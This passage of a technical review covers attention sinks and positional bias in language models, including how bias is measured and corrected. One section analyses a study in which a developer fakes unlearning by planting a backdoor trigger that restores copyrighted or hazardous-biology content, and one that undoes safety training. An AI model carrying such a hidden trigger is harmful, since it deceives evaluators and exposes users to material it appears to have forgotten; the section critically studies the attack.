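The softmax and over-mixing accounts are fairly compatible, because a head with near-zero weights everywhere also mixes very little. They differ over Barbero and colleagues' claim that the sink is necessary for learning from long contexts. The sigmoid models suggest that a head needs some way of doing nothing, and that the sink happens to provide it under softmax. However, the sigmoid experiments used contexts of about 2,000 tokens, so they do not settle what much longer contexts require.

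Neither account explains how a particular model builds its sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the smallest GPT-2, using 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. GPT-2 adds a fixed, learned vector to every query, called a query bias. The first layer transforms the position vector of the first token into one with a few extremely large entries, and the key matrices turn those entries into a key that points the same way as the query bias. As a result, every later token gives the first a high score, whatever either of them means. Ran-Milo and colleagues then interfered with each part and measured the average weight on the first position:

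| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position vector | 0.56 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.25 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.02 |
| Zero the three matching columns of each key matrix | 0.37 |
| Zero three random columns instead | 0.56 |

These causal tests, which have sensible controls, show that GPT-2's sink depends on the token's position and not on the word. The results do not carry over to other models, as Ran-Milo and colleagues stress. Many architectures have no query bias and still develop sinks. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in 20% of the heads of a model they trained without positional encoding. Sinks apparently develop through different mechanisms in different models, which makes it more likely that they do something useful and less likely that a single fix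 will remove them from every model.

### Sinks in other places, and models without them

The attention sink usually forms on the first token, but training can put it elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14% of heads had their sink on the second token and only 2% on the first. When they placed the same fixed token second or third in every training text, the sink formed there. Heavy attention to the first token therefore depends partly on how developers prepare training data.

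Some models also form extra sinks far into the text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, examined long chains of reasoning about mathematics problems. In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text behaved normally until a feed-forward network in layer 22 aligned their vectors with the start marker's. They then began to attract attention as the start marker does, with the same small keys and values. Secondary sinks receive less attention than the main one and last for 2 to 22 layers. They emerge around the depth at which the main sink is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for that weakness.

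Secondary sinks can occur at any position and mostly fall on tokens that carry little meaning. Wong and colleagues found them in several families of Alibaba's Qwen models but not in CodeLlama, and they were more prominent in Qwen models with extra mathematical training. Their effect on the finished text is not yet known. They also make it harder to infer from attention weights which text a model favours, because a peak in the middle of a long document may mark a token that contributes almost nothing.

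If a sink lets an attention head do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing should need it less. Gated attention provides one by computing, from the current input, how much of the attention result to let through. A head can then shut itself off without directing its attention anywhere in particular. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that gating mitigates the sink and improves performance. Gating also reduces the accuracy a model loses when developers store its numbers at lower precision, which the sink's extreme values make harder. According to the survey, removing sinks has been a distinct line of research since 2025. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite two 2025 reports of architectures with little or no sink. Strong attention to the first token is therefore common in language models, but designers can avoid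 it. The sigmoid experiments compared prediction loss, so they don't show whether avoiding it also changes which facts a model finds or which instructions it follows.

### A trigger planted during training

The most direct claim that sinks are a security risk concerns machine unlearning, in which a developer trains a model further so that it no longer reproduces certain material, such as copyrighted books or hazardous biology. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest developer could fake unlearning with a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger. The released model passes the usual tests of forgetting but reproduces the material when the trigger appears in the prompt.

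The attack requires control over training. In Shang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has the model, the data and the training procedure, and publishes the resulting model for others to download. The trigger is not an instruction and works only on a model that has learned to respond to it. When they added it to prompts for a model that had been unlearned without the backdoor, the model still reproduced none of the forgotten text. Someone who can only plant text in a web page or an email cannot create the backdoor, and could at most exploit one that somebody else had put there.

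Shang and colleagues compared triggers at the start, in the middle and at the end of the prompt, and trained a separate model for each case. They used ICLM-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned the Harry Potter books. One score measures how closely a model reproduces the books word for word, and another how well it answers questions about them. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.7 on the first and 45.8 on the second. Honest unlearning reduced these to 0 and 23.9. The table gives the results for the stronger of two versions of the attack, with three kinds of trigger:

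| Trigger | Position | Word for word, with trigger | Questions, without trigger | Questions, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Start | 90.7 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Phrase | Middle | 1.5 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| Phrase | End | 0.5 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| Symbols | Start | 57.2 | 19.9 | 44.7 |
| Symbols | Middle | 0.7 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| Symbols | End | 0.1 | 37.3 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning cue | Start | 79.5 | 22.9 | 43.0 |
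| Reasoning cue | Middle | 0.7 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Reasoning cue | End | 0.1 | 38.0 | 0.3 |

Only triggers at the start restored the text. Some models scored high on the questions with the trigger in the middle, but they scored nearly as high without it, so they had forgotten less.

The attack also worked on other models with the trigger at the start. Zephyr-7B answered 67% of questions about hazardous biology correctly before unlearning. After one form of backdoored unlearning, it answered 32% correctly without the trigger and 58% with it. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 81%, 35% and 70%. But the comparison of trigger positions comes from one model, one set of books and one method of unlearning.

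Shang and colleagues attribute the advantage of placing a trigger at the start to the attention sink, which they define as the first eight tokens. Their trigger begins at the second token, and they argue that a trigger in the sink has more effect on the answer because it receives extra attention. In their main test, they blocked all attention to those eight tokens when running the backdoored model. The word-for-word score fell from 90.7 to 0.1, and the question score from 55.5 to 40.8. But the block also covered the trigger, or at least its first seven tokens. Blocking attention to a trigger would stop the model from responding to it at any position, with or without a sink. The test confirms that the model needs those tokens, but provides little evidence about why the start worked best.

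Another of their results counts against the explanation. They put a few meaningless tokens in front of the trigger without retraining the model. With three, the trigger began at the fifth position, still inside the region they call the sink. If being in that region caused the effect, much of it should have survived, but the word-for-word score fell to 1.4. The model seems to have learned to respond to the trigger at exactly the position where training had always put it. In an ordinary chatbot, a system message would push the user's text back by far more than three tokens, so the attacker would have had to train the backdoor for that layout.

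The results for triggers at the end are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Shang and colleagues suggest that a trigger deeper in the prompt gets too little attention to have a reliable influence. Yet adding symbols at the end lowered the question score from 37.3 to 1.0, and the reasoning cue lowered it from 38.0 to 0.3. These triggers had a large influence, but in the wrong direction, perhaps because they separated the question from its answer. Something similar may explain the word-for-word scores. Tests of verbatim memory usually ask a model to continue a passage, and a trigger in the middle or at the end interrupts the passage, while one at the start leaves it whole. The causal mask offers another explanation that doesn't require a sink, because tokens in the question can take in information only from a trigger that comes before them.

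Shang and colleagues also planted ordinary backdoors, with no unlearning involved, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three of the four attacks succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases at every trigger position, rates so high that they could hide an effect of position. The fourth, which aimed to get around the model's safety training, succeeded in 31% of cases with the trigger at the start, 36% in the middle and 32% at the end. By Gu and colleagues' metric, 93% of this model's heads have a sink, so a strong sink does not by itself make the start the best place for a trigger. Shang and colleagues conclude that position matters only in unlearning, where only a trigger aligned with the sink still works despite the training to forget. That is possible, but their experiments do not rule out the simpler explanations.

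Their measurements do show that training can change what the first positions contribute. The value vectors there were larger in the backdoored model than in the original, so tokens that normally contribute little contributed more. One could test whether the sink was essential to this by blocking attention to the first token alone while leaving the trigger visible, or by planting the same backdoor in a model with sigmoid attention. If the trigger still worked best at the start of the input in a model without a sink, the sink could not be the reason.

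## How positional bias is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

A chart of attention by position is weak evidence about which text a model uses, because a trained model can give its first token more than half of its attention and get almost no information from it. Researchers can also look for positional bias by calculating how sensitive the output is to each token, by removing a piece of text and seeing what changes, or by moving the text and keeping everything else fixed. These measures can disagree about the same model, and some of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

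### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | Where each head gathers information | Whether that information affects the output |
| Gradient attribution | How the output responds to a slight change in a token | The effect of a large change, such as losing the token |
| Ablation (removing text) | How the output changes without the text | Facts that appear twice, and damage from the removal itself |
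| Moving a text | How the model's behaviour depends on position | The reason for the dependence |

Attention weights take the least extra computation to collect, since the model already calculates them when it processes text. Computing a gradient requires an extra backward pass through the network.

Ablation measures how much less likely an answer becomes when a piece of text is removed, which comes closest to the everyday meaning of influence. But it can understate or overstate that influence. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer intact, so both seem unimportant. Deleting the first tokens of a text can make them look very influential when the model only needs something in those positions. Xiao and colleagues found that line breaks there worked almost as well. Deleting text also moves everything after it closer to the start. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and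 Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this shift by leaving the text in place and blocking attention to it in every layer.

Moving a text within the prompt is the only direct test of positional bias, and it works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. However, in a prompt of fixed length, a document near the start is also far from a question at the end. The experimenter must therefore also vary the prompt's length to find out whether closeness to the start or distance from the question matters. Moving one document also shifts some of the others.

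### A counting error in average attention

Attention weights form a table with one row for each query, and a chart by position needs one number for each token. The obvious way to get it is to average each column. Under a causal mask, this produces primacy even when attention is perfectly even:

| Query | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
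| Third token | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fourth token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Suppose each token in a four-token text attends equally to itself and every earlier token. Averaged over all four tokens, the first token receives about eight times as much attention as the last, even though the fourth token, from which the model predicts the next word, attends equally to all four. With 1,000 tokens, the same averaging would give the first token about 7,500 times as much attention as the last.

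The first token's share of the last token's content after two layers of even attention is also 0.52, but that figure measures information that has moved from token to token. In a chart of a single layer, 0.52 reflects only how many queries could attend to each token and how many other tokens those queries could attend to.

The error matters in software that saves memory by deleting the stored tokens with the least total attention. *AhaKV* (2025) shows that this total tends to fall with position because fewer queries can attend to later tokens, so the software is biased towards keeping early text. *On the Efficacy of Eviction Policy for Key-Value Constrained Generative Language Model* (2024) describes a simple correction that divides each token's total by the number of times other tokens attended to it. If each token's attention to itself also counts, the four averages become 0.52, 0.36, 0.29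 and 0.25. The decline is smaller but remains because early queries divide their attention among fewer tokens. Comparing each weight with an even share for that query, or looking only at the last query, removes the decline completely. Even then, a large weight may carry little content if the token's value vector is small, and *CAOTE* (2025) shows that accounting for values can change which token the software should delete.

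### Gradients and layer conductance

Gradient methods can also favour certain positions. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers then used six attribution methods to pick the most important token in each of 1,000 test strings, and repeated this for ten training runs. An unbiased method should pick every position about equally often. They measured the departure from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1.

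For ModernBERT, plain gradients scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.16. LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.07. The size of the bias also depended on the model and the data. On strings of different punctuation marks, plain gradients scored 0.44 for BERT and 0.05 for ModernBERT, so no single correction would work for every model and dataset.

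The six methods disagreed about the same classifiers, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Some may also come from the classifiers, since one trained on noise might respond more to some positions than others, and a good attribution method should report that. Researchers often test an attribution's faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines this as how closely the attribution reflects the model's underlying computation. Two common tests, which compare the prediction with and without the chosen token, gave results near zero for every method here and did not single out plain gradients. BERT and ModernBERT have no causal mask and at most 149 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a chatbot is unknown. Still, the effect is a reason for some caution about gradient evidence, including the influence profiles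 that Herasimchyk and colleagues used to check their theory.

Rahimi and colleagues used a more elaborate gradient method, layer conductance, for their profiles of short texts. They start with a blank input and gradually turn it into the real text. At each step, they multiply the prediction's sensitivity to a vector inside the network by the rate at which that vector is changing, and they add up the results:

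$$C_\ell(s)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s}}{\partial a}\,da$$

Here $f$ is the score of the predicted next token, $h_{\ell,s}$ is the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $a$ runs from 0 for the blank input to 1 for the real one. Conductance measures an effect on the prediction, unlike attention matrices multiplied through the layers.

The recency in these profiles grew across the layers until the last token had nearly all the importance in the final layer. This would happen even if the prediction depended entirely on the first word of the text, because the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector alone. The early layers are therefore more informative, and Phi-2 showed little primacy even in those layers.

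Profiles from eight natural texts correlated above 0.99. But each profile averages over hundreds of words, so it can be this stable even if the model relies on quite different positions from one sentence to the next. In all four models, nouns, verbs and other content words had more primacy than function words such as "the" and "of", which had more recency through most of the network. A single curve for each model therefore leaves out some dependence on content.

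The main limit is that the windows are short. When Rahimi and colleagues lengthened them to fifty words, on two stories and three of the models, recency still grew with depth and the middle of the window became less important, consistent with "lost in the middle". A prompt with several documents can be a hundred times longer than that. Longer windows take a lot of compute because the method needs a forward and a backward pass for every window and layer.

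### Attention as an explanation

By 2019, researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's output. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise the dispute, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that changing the weights often had little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith set individual weights to zero and found that attention partly predicted the effect, but gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one counts as an explanation. Attention's disagreement with gradients is also weaker evidence against it if gradients favour certain positions.

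Part of the problem is that an average over attention heads counts every head equally, even though heads have different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for one kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others attended to text that seemed unrelated to the answer.

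Their method, Attribution with Attention or AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. For a piece of text $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to the text while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran each one 32 times, blocking about half of the tokens at random and recording the probability of the original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new answer needs no further ablations.

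The choice of coefficients for attention heads can remove an apparent primacy effect. In a hypothetical example, one head gives 0.9 of its attention to an opening sentence and 0.05 to a later one, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Averaged across the two heads, the opening sentence scores higher, at 0.5 to 0.325. If ablation shows that the first head's attention has little to do with the answer, AT2 might give that head a coefficient of 0.1 and the second a coefficient of 1. The later sentence then scores higher, at 0.605 to 0.19. Heads like the first are common because of attention sinks.

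Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measuring how much less likely the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On news summaries and three kinds of question answering, AT2 did better than both average attention and gradients for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and about as well as running many new ablations for each answer. Average attention did particularly poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 also did better than average attention and gradients at tracing a DeepSeek model's answers back to its written reasoning.

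AT2 shows that attention provides good information about influence once one knows which heads to use. Because it learns from ablations, it has the same difficulty as ablation with facts that appear twice. Attention could also predict what the model uses without being the reason the model uses it, and testing this requires changing the attention.

### Separating relevance from position

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) looked for a correlation before trying such an intervention. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a question and 20 documents, of which only the tenth contained the answer, and examined the cases in which the model answered wrongly. For each document, they measured the average attention per token just before the model wrote the first word of its answer. This measure avoids the counting error because it uses only one query. Documents near the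 start and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them.

To estimate which document the model had relied on most, the study looked for the one whose wording was most similar to the answer, giving extra weight to distinctive words. In 526 of 712 cases (74%), that document was among the half that received more attention, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The association is clear, but a document that looks relevant might both attract attention and supply words for the answer, without the attention causing the model to use it. Similar wording is also only a rough sign of use, since documents on the same subject share vocabulary. The figure covers only wrong answers.

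Hsieh and colleagues proposed that the attention a document $d$ receives at position $k$ is a sum of two parts and some noise:

$$\text{attention}(d,k)=\text{relevance}(d)+\text{bias}(k)+\text{noise}$$

If a document's attention is the sum of its relevance and a position effect, then the position that gets more attention when two positions are compared using one document should also get more using another. This held in 83% of comparisons on 100 questions. Likewise, the document that gets more attention when two documents are compared at one position should also get more at another, which held in 72%. Both figures would be about 50% if there were no pattern. The additive formula fitted reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A logarithmic version, in which relevance and position multiply, reached 0.75, so the data hardly favour addition over multiplication.

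The formula suggests a way to calibrate attention. Hsieh and colleagues placed the same dummy document at each position in turn and recorded how much attention it received. Its relevance is always the same, so any differences must come from position. They then subtracted the dummy's attention from that of the real document at the same position. With invented figures:

| Position | Real document | Dummy document | Calibrated attention |
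|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Tenth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The first document receives more attention than the tenth, but the tenth receives more than its position would explain. Correcting for position in this way requires an extra run of the model for every position.

In one test, the answer document was placed in the middle, and each method was scored on how often it ranked that document in the top three. Raw attention did so in 36% of cases with 10 documents and 21% with 20, barely better than the 30% and 15% expected by chance. Calibrated attention reached 74% and 68%. It also beat two methods that use the model to judge each document separately, the better of which reached 69% and 58%. The attention weights therefore contained a good deal of information about relevance that the effect of position had obscured.

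Finally, Hsieh and colleagues rescaled the attention weights while the model was answering, so that each document's share reflected its calibrated relevance and the total stayed constant. They tested Vicuna-7B and another open model, Tulu-2-7B, on two sets of questions with 10 or 20 documents. Accuracy improved in 22 of 24 cases, and by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

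The improvement shows that attention affects which document the model uses, but not that positional bias explains all of the original weakness, because the rescaling also favours documents that seem relevant. If the rescaling had only moved attention from the ends to the middle, accuracy should have fallen when the answer was at either end. Accuracy rose almost everywhere, so part of the gain probably comes from the stronger emphasis on relevance. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the root cause of the bias is unclear and that it may sometimes be useful.

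### Changing a single number

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler intervention in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. The lower layers attended mostly to the start or end of the list, whichever string was requested. Layers 15 to 20 attended to the requested pair, but less strongly when it was in the middle. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on the 25th pair, the model retrieved that pair more often. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is direct evidence that attention helps to determine what the model retrieves.

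Yu and colleagues next looked for the source of the positional difference. In the lower layers, they changed the causal mask so that the requested pair could no longer attend to the pairs before it, which should make its vectors resemble those of the first pair in the list. Attention to the requested pair in layers 15 to 20 increased at every position, as did accuracy. They conclude that the mask adds positional information to the tokens' vectors and that later layers respond to it. However, the change also stopped the content of earlier pairs from mixing into the requested one, which might make it easier to find for reasons unrelated to position.

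Another of their experiments is harder to explain in that way. Mistral-7B represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. Yu and colleagues averaged these vectors over 2,000 random texts and found that a few of the numbers, including the 213th, rise or fall steadily from the start of a text to the end. When they subtracted 0.3 from the 213th number in the tokens of the 26th or the 36th pair, that pair received more attention than the first pair, whether or not the question was about it. Altering the model's RoPE position codes had little effect on this number, while cutting the causal mask changed it sharply, which supports the idea that the mask supplies positional information.

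Yu and colleagues turned the discovery into a treatment. In each model, they chose one such number and multiplied it by a factor, usually zero, in the middle layers and only when calculating the last token's attention. The table gives accuracy in percent on lists of 140 pairs, for four of the eight models they tested:

| Model | Start | One quarter | Middle | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
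| Gemma-1.1-7B | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| with scaling | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| with scaling | 95.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 20.4 |
| MPT-30B | 71.4 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 74.0 |
| with scaling | 99.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| with scaling | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 |

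Gemma's bias nearly disappeared, while Llama-2-13B got worse at every position. Yu and colleagues think the number pulls attention towards the start. A test on Vicuna-7B fits this explanation, because multiplying the number by a factor above one shifted attention towards the start and multiplying it by a negative factor shifted attention towards the end. MPT-30B doesn't fit so well, because setting the number to zero raised its accuracy at the start by 28 points and lowered it slightly at the end. The number probably has different functions in different models.

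These gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Yu and colleagues used 100 examples of the same kind of task to choose the number and the factor. When they asked questions about 20 documents instead, average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 9.3 points in five models. On LongBench, a broad collection of long-text tasks, the average score hardly changed. They also point out that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already score almost perfectly on retrieval tests of this kind, which leaves little to correct.

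The doubling experiment and Hsieh and colleagues' rescaling are strong evidence that, when a model has to find a fact, more attention to the right text makes the model more likely to use it. This is not true of attention in general, because more weight on a sink adds almost no content and many heads attend to text that has no bearing on the answer. A curve of attention averaged over all layers and heads mixes these cases, so it can't show by itself which positions the model relies on. All these interventions also concern facts that the user asked for, whereas a model may attend closely to an injected instruction and still not follow it.

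### Sorting documents by attention

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, reorders the documents in a prompt without changing the model. It measures how much attention each document receives as the model writes the first token of its answer, then moves the most-attended documents to the end of the prompt, where models with a recency bias use them best. It repeats these steps several times. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether the repetition is needed because a relevant document in a bad position gets too little attention to reach the end in one pass. If so, correcting the attention scores for position should make one pass enough.

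They estimated the correction from the prompt itself. Most of the roughly 166 documents were irrelevant, so they set aside those with the most attention and used the rest to estimate how much attention each position normally receives. They then subtracted this curve from the raw scores for one model and divided by it for the other. Each model answered 600 questions with about 28,000 tokens of documents:

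| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One pass, raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One pass, corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five passes, raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, which had little room for improvement because a single pass with raw attention already put the relevant document in position 165 on average. The correction helped YaRN-Llama, which has a severe recency bias, but closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five.

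An automated research system designed and ran this study and wrote most of the paper, while the human authors reviewed it and confirmed that the results came from real runs. The system chose its settings on the same questions it used for the final scores, which would normally make the correction look better than it is. The correction's failure to match five passes is therefore more convincing than its 8.7-point gain.

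Tang and colleagues did not establish what the extra passes contribute. Their curve may have been a poor estimate of YaRN-Llama's bias, or no correction of the first pass may have been enough. If the model barely distinguishes a relevant document from the others when it is far from the end, subtracting the effect of position can't increase the difference, but moving the document closer to the end and running the model again might.

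## How finding a fact depends on where it stands

The best-known evidence that models favour the start of a prompt comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,655 Google queries that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were distractors that a search system had ranked as highly relevant. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted a reply as correct if it included an accepted answer.

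Accuracy usually followed the U shape, highest with the answer passage first or last and lowest in between. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. Liu, Lin and colleagues also measured accuracy with no passages at all and with only the answer passage:

| Model | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
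| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

When given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved from memory. A model that already knows half the answers can give many of them wherever the passage is, so it probably fails to find the passage more often than it answers wrongly.

A second test avoided this problem by using pairs of random strings, which no model could have memorised. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs and had to return the partner of one string. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position, so even in 2023 the U shape was not universal. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst in the middle. LongChat-13B had trouble at the start of the list because it tended to write code for looking up the string instead of giving the answer, so a low score at one position doesn't always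 mean that the model failed to find the text there.

Repeating the request before the list as well as after it almost solved the string task. A longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% on lists of 300 pairs, up from 45.6% at its worst position. Under a causal mask, the pairs cannot attend to a request that comes after them, so the model has to process them with no indication of which one to return. However, repeating the question hardly changed the curve for Wikipedia passages, so this limitation cannot be the main reason for the U shape there.

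The curve also varied with model size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was biased only toward recent text, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions had U-shaped curves. MPT-30B had a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions before it was trained to follow instructions and about 4 points afterwards, so that training did not create the pattern.

### Length as a share of the context window

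Later studies disagreed about whether the U shape was real. Those with prompts below about 6,000 tokens tended to find it, while one with prompts of about 100,000 did not. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suspected that the share of the model's context window a prompt fills was a better measure than its number of tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. A prompt of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token window.

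The study tested six open models, two for each context window size (about 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens), and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. Each prompt had a few invented facts, such as who is younger than whom, at the start, middle or end of a long stretch of irrelevant text. The model had to judge whether a statement was true. The test used four sets of 100 problems, and each problem had one question that required only retrieval and one that required reasoning.

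If $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ are the accuracies with the relevant text first, in the middle and last, the measures of bias are

$$\text{primacy}=a_F-a_M \qquad \text{recency}=a_L-a_M$$

The lost-in-the-middle score is the sum of primacy and recency if both are positive, and zero otherwise. On average, this score was high until the prompt filled about half the context window, and then it fell sharply. It peaked at about 38% of the window for retrieval and 25% for reasoning. Past the halfway point, primacy dropped steeply. For retrieval it became negative, so models did worse with the relevant text at the start than in the middle. Recency grew until the halfway point and then levelled off. When Llama-3-70B had to reason with a full window, it did best with the relevant text at the end, worse with it in the middle, and worst with it at the start.

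A lost-in-the-middle score of zero can therefore hide a larger positional bias, as these invented accuracies show:

| Window filled | First | Middle | Last | Primacy | Recency | Lost-in-the-middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 80 | 92 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 100% | 65 | 75 | 92 | −10 | 17 | 0 |

The score falls from 22 to zero, but the gap between the best and worst positions grows from 12 points to 27. Studies that find no lost-in-the-middle effect in very long prompts may have tested models that depend heavily on position.

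Primacy weakened at about the same share of the window in models with very different window sizes. Half the window is 4,000 tokens in an 8,000-token model and 64,000 in a 128,000-token model, so the share seems to matter more than the token count. To explain this, Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may be trained on more short texts than long ones, or that short texts more often have their important information at the beginning or end, but they tested neither idea. They found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with Wikipedia pages, using factual questions that three of the models could not answer without the right page, so the models' memory of the facts is an unlikely explanation.

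*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long prompts, found a similar pattern. It placed the relevant text at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and models generally did best when the text was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the text in the middle than at the start, although some models, such as Llama-3, tended to favour the beginning. The start of a prompt is therefore often a good position for retrieval when the prompt is short relative to the model's context window, but it can be the worst when the window is nearly full.

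### Twenty documents and newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They put the answer document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points, without extended reasoning:

| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
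|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but a much shallower one than GPT-3.5-Turbo had in 2023. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less positional bias. The table supports this from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After that, size makes little difference. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, and its gap in Arabic is more than twice as large.

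Chance could account for the smallest gaps, because the difference between the best and worst of five positions can never be negative. Suppose a model had no positional bias, but moving the answer document between any two positions randomly changed the result on one question in ten. With 500 questions, the best and worst positions would still differ by about 2.3 points on average, which is more than GPT-5.2's gap in English. If Li and colleagues marked 500 questions right or wrong, each question would be worth 0.2 points. Gaps such as 2.1 and 8.5 are not multiples of 0.2, so the scores may come from a slightly different number of questions.

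The test was probably also easier than the 2023 test. Li and colleagues drew their 19 distractors at random from the same dataset, whereas Liu, Lin and colleagues chose passages that looked relevant. If only one document is about the subject of the question, a model can find it by topic alone.

Thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, performed more evenly across positions. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with and without this mode. For V3.2, they also examined 65 questions on which thinking helped. The ordinary version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these and had missed the most relevant document in 28%, while the remaining 34% had no clear explanation. This breakdown excludes any questions on which thinking made the model worse. Thinking may help because the model can restate the relevant facts in its reasoning,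 which puts them close to the answer wherever they first appeared, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

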